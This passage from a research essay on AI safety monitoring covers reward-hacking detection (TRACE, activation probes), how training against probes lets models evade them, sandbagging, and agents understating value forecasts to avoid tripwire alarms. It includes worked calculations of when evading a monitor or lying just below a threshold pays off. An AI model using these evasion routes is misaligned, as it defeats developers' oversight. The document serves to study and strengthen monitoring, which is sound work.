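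The rival method was a second language model that read the written reasoning and judged whether it was a hack. TRACE outperformed the strongest such monitor, which had 72 billion parameters, by over 65% in mathematics. It outperformed a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in coding. These are gains in F1, a score lowered by both false alarms and missed hacks. The paper does not specify whether they are relative gains or percentage points.

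In a test closer to real use, a single 3-billion-parameter model received some problems with the hint and some without. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the text monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored only 0.6, and the monitor scored below 0.1. The text monitors had particular trouble with models that worked through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. TRACE caught these because the forced answers were negative from early on.

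*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares one researcher with the original paper, reports less encouraging results for early detection. It tested TRACE on models that had started to hack but were not yet doing so almost every time. TRACE's F1 was again about 0.6 in coding. In mathematics it was at most 0.53 in the early steps, when a warning would be most useful. The follow-up's own detector, which uses gradients computed inside the model, did better.

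The researchers also used TRACE to remove suspected hacks from training data. In mathematics, a model retrained on the remaining data solved 35.0% of problems without hacking, compared with 32.0% for one retrained on randomly selected data. In coding, the figures were 15.4% and 15.9%, both below the 19.6% solved before any retraining.

### When skill looks like a shortcut

A model may also reach the reward early because it has become good at the task. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered about half of the questions that take a person three minutes, and the length of question that frontier models can answer half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. On three-minute questions, GPT-5.5's reward curve would therefore start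 at about 0.5 on average, even without a loophole.

Early answers are common in smaller models too. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer ordinary tasks before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it. The answer never changed in 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, 8% to 31% of numerical problems, and 87% to 99% of software tool choices. There was no consistent trend with model size.

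The last figure is a problem for monitoring agents, which choose tools constantly. If the threshold came from harder problems, TRACE would flag most correct tool choices as hacks. Setting the threshold from tool choices would avoid this, but their scores would already be so high that a shortcut could hardly raise them.

How much this matters depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), forced answers were accurate from the start on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but improved gradually on GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) used a task that requires tracking a series of swaps. A 14-billion-parameter model was always right when it wrote out its steps, even after 24 swaps. Without written steps, none of the 12 capable models got more than about 5% right on four or more swaps, compared with 4% for guessing. An early reward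 on a task like this would be strong evidence of a loophole, at least for models of that size.

TRACE's experiments included models that improved without hacking. Their TRACE scores stayed flat or fell during training, apparently because the models were making fuller use of their reasoning. This reduces the risk of false alarms about hacking, but it also means that TRACE can miss a real capability gain, such as when a model learns to solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

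The score can also rise with no change in ability, because it depends on the share of the reasoning used rather than the number of tokens. Suppose a model always finds the answer after 400 tokens. If it stops at 500, the reward arrives 80% of the way through and the score is about 0.2. If training teaches it to keep checking its work until token 2,000, the reward arrives 20% of the way through and the score is about 0.8. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation by comparing the trained model with the original on clean questions.

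### Fresh problems without the loophole

To separate skill from a shortcut, a developer can test the model on new problems of the same kind and difficulty, with the loophole removed. Suppose the area on the training problems has risen from 0.31 to 0.76. The new problems could give three kinds of result:

| Area on fresh problems | Reward after full reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | The task has become easy for the model |
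| 0.31 | 0.9 | The model can do the task but was using a shortcut |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | The model depends on the shortcut |

Investigators can ignore the first result when monitoring for reward hacking, but not when using a capability tripwire, because the result may indicate the gain the tripwire is meant to detect. They can use the comparison to identify the kind of change, but not to determine whether it is safe.

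Replacing a hint with a wrong one is a stricter test than removing it, because a model that can solve the problem may still copy the wrong answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, also ran each of 50 school-level math problems with and without the answer as a hint. This keeps difficulty constant, so an easy problem should produce an early answer both times.

These tests are simple when the researchers planted the loophole themselves. But developers need TRACE more when they don't know what the loophole is, and then they can't deliberately remove it. In practice, they can instead write new problems with an independent scoring method and hope the loophole doesn't carry over.

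Hidden tests for code work this way. In *SpecBench*, strong and weak models both scored near the maximum on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests showed which programs worked. But hidden tests drawn from the same source can have the same gaps. *EvilGenie* held back up to ten tests per problem, and in three cases Claude Code passed all of them with a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. Some honest programs also failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual input. Language models that judged the code directly did better than the hidden tests.

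Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to find a loophole using only the TRACE scores. They sorted responses into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and asked a language model what distinguished them. It correctly identified the loophole, which was that answers had been planted as problem numbers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can uncover an unknown loophole.

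Comparing responses seems to help language models recognise hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a collection of 517 coding runs, also called TRACE but unrelated to the TRACE method. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of hacks when it saw runs in groups and 45% when it saw each one alone.

### Repeated sampling and the need for a score

For math problems, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut. With four cuts, that adds 20 answers per response. This takes little compute if each answer is a number, but a lot if it is a whole program. For code, they sampled only one answer per cut and used the share of tests it passed.

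Small samples also make the score noisy. With five answers that each earn 0 or 1, the four-cut area has a standard error of up to about 0.1. This is small compared with the difference between 0.31 and 0.76, but it can push many borderline responses over a threshold. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The monitor must also calculate a reward at every cut. This is easy for a math problem with a known answer, but much harder for an agent that is trying to get into a server. To force an early answer, the monitor would have to make the agent act before it had finished planning, then wait to see whether the action worked. A developer could do this safely only in a sealed copy of the environment, and might have to run the copy to the end of the task to get any score.

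Shen and colleagues don't need a reward because they compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer. They cut off a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five answers each time. The model typically settled on its final answer 73% of the way through its response without the hint and 3% of the way through with it. The AUROC for telling the two conditions apart was 0.878, rising to 0.931 for problems the model answered correctly in both conditions.

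This version measures when the model settles on an answer, whether or not that answer earns reward, so a confident mistake can look like a shortcut. The model was also responding to a hint in its prompt and had not been through training that rewarded hacking. At this sampling rate, a 600-token response requires about 100 forced answers. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable for audits but too much computation for continuous monitoring, and suggest checking a few early points first. They treat an early answer as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of hacking.

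Neither version is well suited to a shortcut that takes a lot of effort. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the hint as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, models took longer to learn the hack but still earned almost the full reward. The models also tended to write out the calculation, which made the hack easier for a text monitor to catch. Breaking into a server to steal an answer key would require far more steps, so the expected reward might stay low until the agent was nearly finished. For complex loopholes, the researchers suggest telling the model to finish its reasoning, rather than to answer immediately, and measuring how quickly it can do so.

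Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to produce the hacked answer only after their full reasoning, which would hide the hack from the monitor. They did not test this.

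## Reward-hacking probes before and after training against them

Other researchers have tested whether training against a detector teaches a model to evade it. Their detectors were probes that identify reward hacking from the model's activations.

Reward-hacking probes learn from examples of known cheating, whereas a value probe learns from whether the model succeeded. The parcel robot's value estimate may rise as much when the robot learns to open doors as when it discovers the barcode trick. A probe trained on barcode tricks and honest deliveries should respond only to the trick. But somebody has to supply the examples, and the probe would not respond to a dangerous skill that the robot used honestly. Reward-hacking probes therefore could not replace a value tripwire, but experiments on them show how training can change a signal inside the network.

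### Detecting hacks in models not trained against the probe

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. The monitor processes the activations in three steps:

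1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few active features, converts the activations for each token at the last four layers.
2. A linear classifier estimates the probability that those features came from the hacking version.
3. The monitor averages the probabilities over all tokens and layers, and counts the answer as a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

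The researchers tested the classifier on model versions absent from its training data, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, its F1 was 0.76 to 0.95 on these versions and 0.78 to 0.96 on those trained only on hacking examples. But flagging every answer would score 0.89 if 80% of the answers were hacks. The classifier also learned to tell two versions of a model apart, so it may partly detect the fine-tuning rather than the cheating.

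In Llama, the signal was high early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An alarm that ran during the reasoning would therefore need a separate baseline for each model and stage. The monitor itself averages the signal over the whole reasoning, so it gives a result only when the reasoning is complete.

Averaging a probe's scores can also hide a short spike. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that the highest score in the run-up to an action predicted hacking better than the average did. They studied a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. They built the probe from just 24 labelled runs. It measures how far the model's activations lie along the direction from sentences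 in which the model declined to cheat to sentences in which it cheated.

The probe triggers a correction instead of a pause. If a token's score is above a threshold, the system subtracts the excess from the activations, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Lower thresholds correct more tokens:

| Threshold | Hacked the faulty tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27% | 75% |
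| 0 | 10% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 72% |
| −16 | 0% | 73% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the differences in solved tasks could easily be chance, and the true hacking rate behind the observed 0% could be as high as about 4%. The fall from 27% is still clear. A mistaken correction does far less harm than a mistaken pause, so developers can tolerate many more mistaken corrections. The same correction would not suit a value alarm, because lowering the agent's expectation of success would not remove its new ability.

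Thresholds may not carry over to other kinds of task. When Meek and colleagues moved from code to written questions, the distribution of activations changed, so they had to use 91 of the 400 examples to choose new settings. On the remaining examples, shifting the activations along the same direction reduced hacking from 42% to 28%.

### A monitor prepared before the cheating starts

Both of these probes needed a model that already cheated. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this requirement by having a separate language model write the examples. In some, the solver cheated. In others, it considered cheating but solved the problem honestly, and in the rest, cheating never came up. The researchers fed these texts through a 20-billion-parameter model that did not yet cheat, recorded its activations and trained the monitor on them.

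After reinforcement learning had made hacking common, the monitor flagged all 278 hacked answers in a test set of 553. It also flagged 14 of the 275 other answers, but ten of those 14 contained hacking-related passages. In one, the model had decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code. The researchers had looked at the trained model's outputs when they chose the alarm threshold, so the test was not entirely blind. The false-alarm rate of 5% is low when about half the answers are hacked, but it would be high if hacking were rare.

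When the researchers used the monitor to steer the model away from hacking as it wrote, detected hacks fell from 24 in 64 answers to none, although more problems went unanswered. Some answers at stronger settings still returned memorised test outputs instead of computing them, a kind of cheating missing from the monitor's training examples. A value estimate might have reacted to this, since it doesn't depend on a list of known cheats.

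### Reward shaping and direct penalties

Developers can train a model against a probe in two ways. In reward shaping, they subtract the probe's score from the reward. With a direct penalty, they add the score to the loss, which training minimises, so the training algorithm calculates how to change the model's weights to lower the score.

Suppose a model cheats in half of its answers, and a probe scores each cheating answer 0.9 and each honest one 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If training reduces cheating to 10% of answers, the average falls to 0.18. But training could instead change the activations so that cheating answers also score 0.1. The average would then be 0.1, even though the model still cheated in half of its answers.

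Reward shaping pushes mainly towards the first outcome, because it makes low-scoring answers more likely without calculating how to lower the score of a given answer. A direct penalty includes that calculation, so it pushes directly towards the second outcome. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write the two effects as separate terms of the gradient, the calculation that determines how training adjusts each weight. They could then run the same training with and without the second term.

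Their main test used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to combine numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file that the model had been told not to read. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs in which the model peeked from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted the probe's score from the reward, peeking almost disappeared, with or without the second term, and the model solved 96% to 98% of problems without opening the file. Some of these solutions may not have been honest, because the prompt gave a range whose lowest number was always the target, and the model could have learned that pattern.

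The effect also appeared on 512 chess puzzles that were not used in training and came with a similar forbidden file. The model peeked at the file in 30% of puzzles before any training, 99% after ordinary training, and at most 0.4% after training with the probe.

The two forms of training looked equally successful when judged by behavior, but they affected the probe differently. Fel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of forbidden actions and the share of permitted ones that a probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

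| Training | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | Not needed |
| Score affects the reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Gradients also pass through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |

Refitting means training a new probe of the same kind on the changed model's activations. The researchers got these activations by feeding old, labelled runs through the new model, so they didn't need the new model to cheat. Refitting was worthwhile even with reward shaping. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 flags 13% of permitted actions if it makes both kinds of error at the same rate.

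The same pattern appeared when Fel and colleagues trained two other models to avoid harmful answers. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one of the models, it was 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. The training used a probe at layer 19, but fixed probes at other layers from about layer 6 upwards also became less accurate, which makes a second fixed probe elsewhere in the same network a poor backup.

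### When the threshold fails but the signal survives

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two methods over 720 training steps, twice as long as the training that first produced the hacking. Their version of reward shaping penalized each flagged token and removed the bonus for passing the tests from heavily flagged answers. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs. When the researchers fed the 553 old answers through the trained models, the monitor still flagged nearly all the hacked ones.

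The researchers also tried direct penalties with four kinds of monitor, running each three times. By step 720, none of the monitors flagged any of the old hacked answers. Hacking eventually emerged in ten of the 12 runs. The monitors also flagged nothing in the other two, so the absence of flags did not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that was hacking freely.

One of these monitors still ranked hacking tokens above others, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993, but its scores no longer reached the alarm threshold. For example, if scores for hacking fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and scores for honest work fall from 0.2 to 0.01, the ranking is still perfect, but an alarm set at 0.7 never goes off. Lowering the threshold might repair such a monitor, but this would have to be checked on the model's new behaviour, because the test used old answers and a model trained to lower the monitor's score may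 also have learned to cheat in ways those answers do not cover.

Reward shaping depends on a probe that does not flag honest work. A simpler probe in the same study also flagged ordinary text, and training with it had to stop at step 90 because the reward fell to zero.

### Evasion through reward alone

Training against a probe can defeat it even when no gradients pass through the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole in the tests, and reduced the reward whenever a probe detected hacking. The model still learned to hack in most runs.

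To find out how the cheating went undetected, the researchers ran the same cheating answers through the original model and the trained one, and compared the probe's scores. A low score on the original model meant that the probe failed to detect that kind of answer even before training, while a lower score on the trained model than on the original meant that training had changed the activations. The models first began giving kinds of answer that the probe failed to detect. Their activations shifted later, once hacking was common, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

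Reward alone could cause such a shift by selection. Some cheating answers happen to produce activations that score slightly lower, so they keep more of their reward, and training reinforces whatever produced them. This may be why reward shaping preserved the monitor better in the other two studies, where hacking stopped early and left few cheating answers to select from. But having fewer cheating answers can't be the whole explanation. When Wong and colleagues tried a probe trained on hacks from the same coding environment, it suppressed hacking, yet the activations on new runs still shifted by 0.32.

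A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work once a model was trained against it. The researchers simulated monitors that made errors at random, and those with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random errors give a model no pattern to exploit. In this environment, a successful hack earned 3.5, and the standard penalty was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Hacking earns more than honest attempts once the catch rate falls below 75%, and a model can push it that low by favouring the kinds of hack the monitor tends to miss.

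In another task, the model wrote biographies and hacked the reward by inventing facts. The probe detected 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

Small penalties didn't affect the probe, but they didn't stop the hacking either. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively but came with larger shifts in the activations. In the most severe setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

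Wong and colleagues had more success dropping flagged answers from training than penalising them. The activations then did not shift, probably because the model no longer got a training signal for lowering its probe score. Some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed. Making the problems easier also helped, since a model that can earn the reward honestly has less to gain from cheating. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

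### Where the information goes

Fel and colleagues used a small mathematical model to explain why refitting a probe usually works. Suppose a network uses some information to do its task, and developers block the direction in its activations that carries that information. The network makes errors without it, and training reduces those errors by writing the information along another direction that the next layer can read. The old probe still reads the blocked direction, but a refitted probe finds the new one. The more the information helps with the task, the faster it returns.

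A linear probe can stop working if developers keep refitting it and training against each new version. In a simulation with a small network, the researchers recalculated the blocked direction at regular intervals. A linear probe could still recover the information well when updates were 20 or more steps apart, but it recovered almost nothing when they were ten or fewer steps apart, even though the network used the information as effectively as before.

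The network had learned to store the information in combination with an unrelated feature. Suppose *u* is +1 when an agent is cheating and −1 when it is not, and *c* is an unrelated feature that is equally often +1 or −1. If the network stores *c* and the product *u* × *c*, neither number alone contains any information about *u*, and every weighted sum of the two has the same average whether or not the agent is cheating. A linear probe that relies on a difference in averages therefore can't detect the cheating. But multiplying the two numbers gives *u*, because *c* × *c* = 1. A probe that can multiply its inputs could therefore recover *u*, and in the simulation a small neural network did so almost perfectly.

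This happened in a toy network, and refitted linear probes were enough in all of the study's language-model experiments. Still, it is a reason to keep refitted probes out of training. When a probe stops detecting its target, Fel and colleagues suggest that developers refit the same kind of probe, then try a more complex one, then look at another layer, and finally have a different model examine the inputs and outputs. In some of their image classifiers, though, training removed all of the unwanted information from the final layer, and more complex probes failed too.

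### A separate reader for value estimates

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model against a probe of its expected success, but the same mechanism should apply. Directly penalizing high value estimates would train the network to produce low readings regardless of its real prospects. Pausing the agent during training would act as reward shaping if the pauses reduced its reward. An agent that uses an estimate of its prospects to choose its next step would probably keep computing one, so a refitted probe might recover it.

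It is therefore safest to keep at least one value probe that has no influence on the loss, the reward or the choice of training data, and to refit it after each round of training. Refitting is harder for a value probe than for a hacking probe. A hacking probe's old labels remain valid because a passage that shows cheating still does so after the model changes. A value label such as "the agent succeeds from here 30% of the time" may be wrong as soon as the agent improves. Refitting the probe to old success rates would train it to miss the improvement, so developers need fresh runs of the new model to refit it properly.

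A frozen copy of an earlier model could serve as another reader. Fel and colleagues scored answers with a separate frozen model, whose activations training could not change, and this gave the best honest results on the chess puzzles. For a value alarm, a frozen copy could detect that an agent had found a password, since the password appears in the text, but detecting that overnight training had made the agent better at using one requires a probe on the agent's own activations.

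A separate judge can still share weaknesses with the one used in training. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy on the resulting answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

Developers can check for this kind of failure by keeping a fixed set of test cases, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with their 553 answers. For a value alarm, the set could contain harmless tasks in which the agent finds a tool that makes success much more likely. If the alarm stops responding to these discoveries after a round of training, but the agent still benefits from them, the probe needs refitting or a new threshold.

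The developers' decisions can also undermine a separate reader. Suppose the reader misses one bad model in ten, and a team keeps changing its training method until the reader raises no alarm. If every method produces a bad model and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 88%. The team would then have selected a bad model that the reader can't detect, even though the training code never used the reader.

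## Reasons for an agent to report low estimates

Training against a probe lowers its readings because low readings earn the model a better score. A tripwire can have the same effect even if nobody penalises high estimates, because an alarm stops the run and the agent loses the reward it would have earned. An agent that foresees this has a reason to understate how much reward it expects. Ordinary training can also push a critic's estimates down even if the agent doesn't foresee the loss.

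### An agent with something to lose

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out when this would benefit an agent. Its model is a type of bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards, like someone choosing between slot machines.

The agent faces 50 test tasks and picks one of five actions on each. Each outcome has a danger score of 0, 10, 20, 50, 70 or 90. In this model, the agent wants high scores, perhaps because its training made it helpful even with dangerous requests. But if its total score reaches a threshold, the testers shut it down or retrain it, and it loses all its points. Otherwise, they release it, and it can use its favourite action freely for a further period.

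Roughly, holding back is the better choice when:

fall in the chance of release × (points so far + value of the free period) > extra points now

The favourite action averages 78.4 points and the weakest 2.4, a difference of 76. Suppose the agent has 60 points and expects 100 free steps, which are worth 7,840. It should hold back if its favourite action would lower its chance of release by more than 76 ÷ (60 + 7,840), or about one percentage point. With only ten free steps, the figure is nine percentage points. Dyer and colleagues prove a more careful version of this rule for totals close to the threshold.

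In a simulation of the best strategy with a threshold of 1,000, the agent used its favourite action for about the first five to ten tasks and then mixed in weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it switched sooner and relied mostly on the weakest action.

### Sandbagging or incompetence

Dyer and colleagues offer a statistical test that needs only the sequence of scores. It compares the likelihood of that sequence if the agent sandbags optimally with its likelihood if the agent is incompetent and always uses the weakest action. The favourite action scores 90 on 75% of tasks and the weakest action scores 90 on only 1%, so even a few high scores are strong evidence of sandbagging.

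In 10,000 simulated runs of each kind, the test was almost perfect at a threshold of 500, however long the free period was. At thresholds of 200 and 100, it got worse as the free period grew. At 100 it became almost useless, although the paper is inconsistent about how long the free period had to be for this to happen.

The rules of the model explain this pattern. An agent that values its freedom enormously takes no risks, but it may still be able to use its favourite action safely near the end. If the threshold is 500 and the agent has 100 points with four tasks left, those tasks can add at most 360, so it can aim for high scores on all of them, and the test detects this. If the threshold is 100, a score of 90 is safe only on the last task, and only if the total is still 0. That happens in about 8% of runs, and in the rest the agent acts exactly like an incompetent one. The strictest threshold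 is also a poor measure of danger, because an agent that always used the weakest action would reach it in more than half of its runs.

So the test works only because the agent wants danger scores for their own sake. An agent that cared only about being released would have no reason to use up its spare points and would look incompetent at any threshold. An agent that reports forecasts to a value alarm similarly gains nothing from a high forecast.

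An accurate value estimate could expose this kind of sandbagging if it covered the agent's whole future. In the model, the agent's value is its expected score during the test plus its chance of release times the value of the free period. Even an agent that always used the weakest action under the strictest threshold would have about a 45% chance of release. With 100 free steps, that chance adds about 3,500 points to the agent's value, although it scores only 2.4 per task. But the estimate from a critic trained on test scores would leave out the free period.

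There is evidence of sandbagging outside such models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites research in which some language models underperformed on purpose. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect when nobody knows the model's real ability.

### A forecast just below the threshold

A self-forecast is something the agent can choose, and a small lie may be enough. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success and the alarm goes off at any forecast of 0.8 or more. The developers mark forecasts by squared error, so a forecast of *r* costs (1 − *r*)² if the agent succeeds and *r*² if it fails. The expected costs are:

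- honest forecast of 0.9: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.0900
- forecast of 0.79: 0.9 × 0.21² + 0.1 × 0.79² = 0.1021

Lying raises the agent's penalty by 0.0121, the square of the 0.11 by which it understated its chances. The agent therefore gains from underreporting whenever it values continuing at more than 0.0121, in the same units as the penalty. If the reward for success is 1, continuing is worth 0.9, about 74 times the added penalty.

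This calculation assumes that the developers score the forecast against what would have happened without the alarm. If they instead count every stopped run as a failure, the agent has a reason to underreport even if it cares only about accuracy. An honest forecast of 0.9 stops the run, giving a squared error of 0.81. A forecast of 0.79 lets the run continue, and its expected squared error is 0.1021. No forecast is accurate here, because the chance of success is 90% after any forecast below 0.8 and zero after any forecast of 0.8 or higher.

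Letting most of the flagged runs continue doesn't solve this. If reviewers permanently stop only one in 20, the chance of success after an alarm is 85.5%. A forecast of 0.855 would be exactly right, but its average loss would be 0.124, still more than 0.1021.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the general problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, normally gives the best average score to an honest forecast. They prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, a dishonest forecast can score better under any strictly proper rule. In their simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. An accurate forecast always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, but an alarm with a fixed threshold changes the outcome abruptly, so there may be no accurate forecast. For forecasts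 of success or failure, they also show that rules can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but only if a small change in the forecast has a limited effect on the outcome.

### How stopped runs lower a critic's estimates

A critic does not choose its output. Training adjusts it to predict the rewards in its data, and an alarm can change those data.

Suppose the parcel robot has learned to open doors, so that a completed run now earns 9.5. The alarm stops any run that starts with an estimate of 8 or more, and the training software records the stopped run as worth 0. After each run, the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the recorded result.

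| Run | Estimate before | Alarm | Recorded result | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | Yes | 0 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 8.10 | Yes | 0 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 7.29 | No | 9.5 | 7.51 |
| 4 | 7.51 | No | 9.5 | 7.71 |
| 5 | 7.71 | No | 9.5 | 7.89 |
| 6 | 7.89 | No | 9.5 | 8.05 |
| 7 | 8.05 | Yes | 0 | 7.25 |

After two stopped runs, the estimate falls below the threshold and no longer triggers the alarm. The robot then completes four runs with its new ability before the estimate rises above the threshold again, and the cycle repeats. The alarm eventually stops only about one run in five, although the robot's ability never changes. A probe trained on success and failure would drift in the same way if its labels counted stopped runs as failures.

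The estimate can't settle because, as with the forecast, no value matches the results it produces. An estimate below 8 leads to results of 9.5, and an estimate above 8 leads to results of 0. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a supervisor overrides an action only if the agent is certain to choose it. As long as the agent is not certain to choose the action, it is worth at least 2.8, more than the best alternative at 2, so the agent should always choose it. But once the agent always does, the supervisor overrides the action and its value falls to −0.8.

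If the robot's other rewards were negative, the distortion would be reversed, as with the wrongly valued endings in *DERAIL*. A stopped run would look better than a completed one, and training would teach the robot to trigger the alarm.

The remedy depends on whether the agent is choosing or adapting. Developers have to consider what the agent gains from a low estimate if they rely on its forecasts, and what the training data contain if they rely on a critic or probe. Choosing and adapting can overlap, because an agent that deliberately holds back gets poor results, and a critic trained on those results will accurately predict more of them.

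### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. Its designers wanted it to learn the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning algorithms can do this because interruptions don't affect what they learn.

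Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions instead of as part of its world. Whether the override affects learning depends on how the algorithm updates its Q-values. Suppose the parcel robot stands at a door, where going through is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 5, and an alarm forces it to wait. Q-learning updates the previous estimate from the highest Q-value available, which is still 9.5. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes, so it updates from 5 and the earlier estimate falls. Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if it instead uses an action drawn from what the robot would have done without the override.

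These results do not fully protect a tripwire. The overrides leave the run going, but a tripwire may end it. If the software records the end as a final result of 0, there is no later Q-value to use, and Q-learning will learn the 0 as well. The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the probability that an override works must stay below 100% while the agent is learning and can only approach it gradually. To meet this condition, a tripwire would have to let some suspicious runs continue, which would sometimes let a dangerous action through.

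Most of the algorithms used for language models are in the affected group. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, as unsafe without modification, but says a simple change can sometimes fix them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method that searches directly for a better policy is easy to fix.

Langlois and Everitt tested what agents learn when a supervisor checks them in a simulation. The agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and could either complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in its scoring for one extra point. If it chose the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

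| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, modified Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 3 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. Evolution strategies try random variations of a policy and favour the ones that earn more reward. The method has no model of the supervisor and no goal of deceiving anyone, yet it produced an agent that behaved well only when checked. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they made the flaw in the scoring obvious.

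However, an algorithm that ignores interruptions can also ignore damage to itself. In another test, the same two algorithms left an off switch alone but also drank whisky that made most of their later moves random, because they took no account of anything that changed their actions.

### What to record when the alarm stops a run

The simplest way to fix a critic is to stop recording zeros. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) corrected the same mistake in training runs that end at a time limit. They used the critic's own estimate at the stopping point in place of the rewards that would have followed. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Pardo and colleagues say the method is valid whenever a run stops for reasons outside the task, which would include an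 alarm.

For the parcel robot, the first stopped run would count as 9 instead of 0, so the estimate would stay at 9 and the alarm would keep going off. But Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable predictions at the stopping point. A tripwire stops the agent where its predictions may be least reliable. If the high estimate comes from low sun on a wall, the robot never gets far enough to discover the mistake, and the false alarm repeats indefinitely. Completing the run in a sealed copy of the environment would provide a real result whether the estimate was right or wrong.

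Deleting interrupted runs altogether is riskier. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two options, worth 1/2 and 1/3. Some runs of the worse option are interrupted, and once those are deleted, the remaining runs are worth 2/3. The agent therefore switches to the worse option, which also gets it interrupted more often.

A tripwire would usually bias the estimates downward, because the alarm removes the most promising runs. Suppose the robot finds an open door in half of its runs, and runs with an open door are worth 9.5 while the others are worth 5. Its starting estimate should be 7.25, but if the stopped runs are left out of training, the critic learns 5. The estimate would then rise more at the door than it should, so an alarm on TD errors would still work. But an alarm that compared this week's starting estimates with last week's could miss the gain completely.

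### Checking forecasts and paying for accuracy

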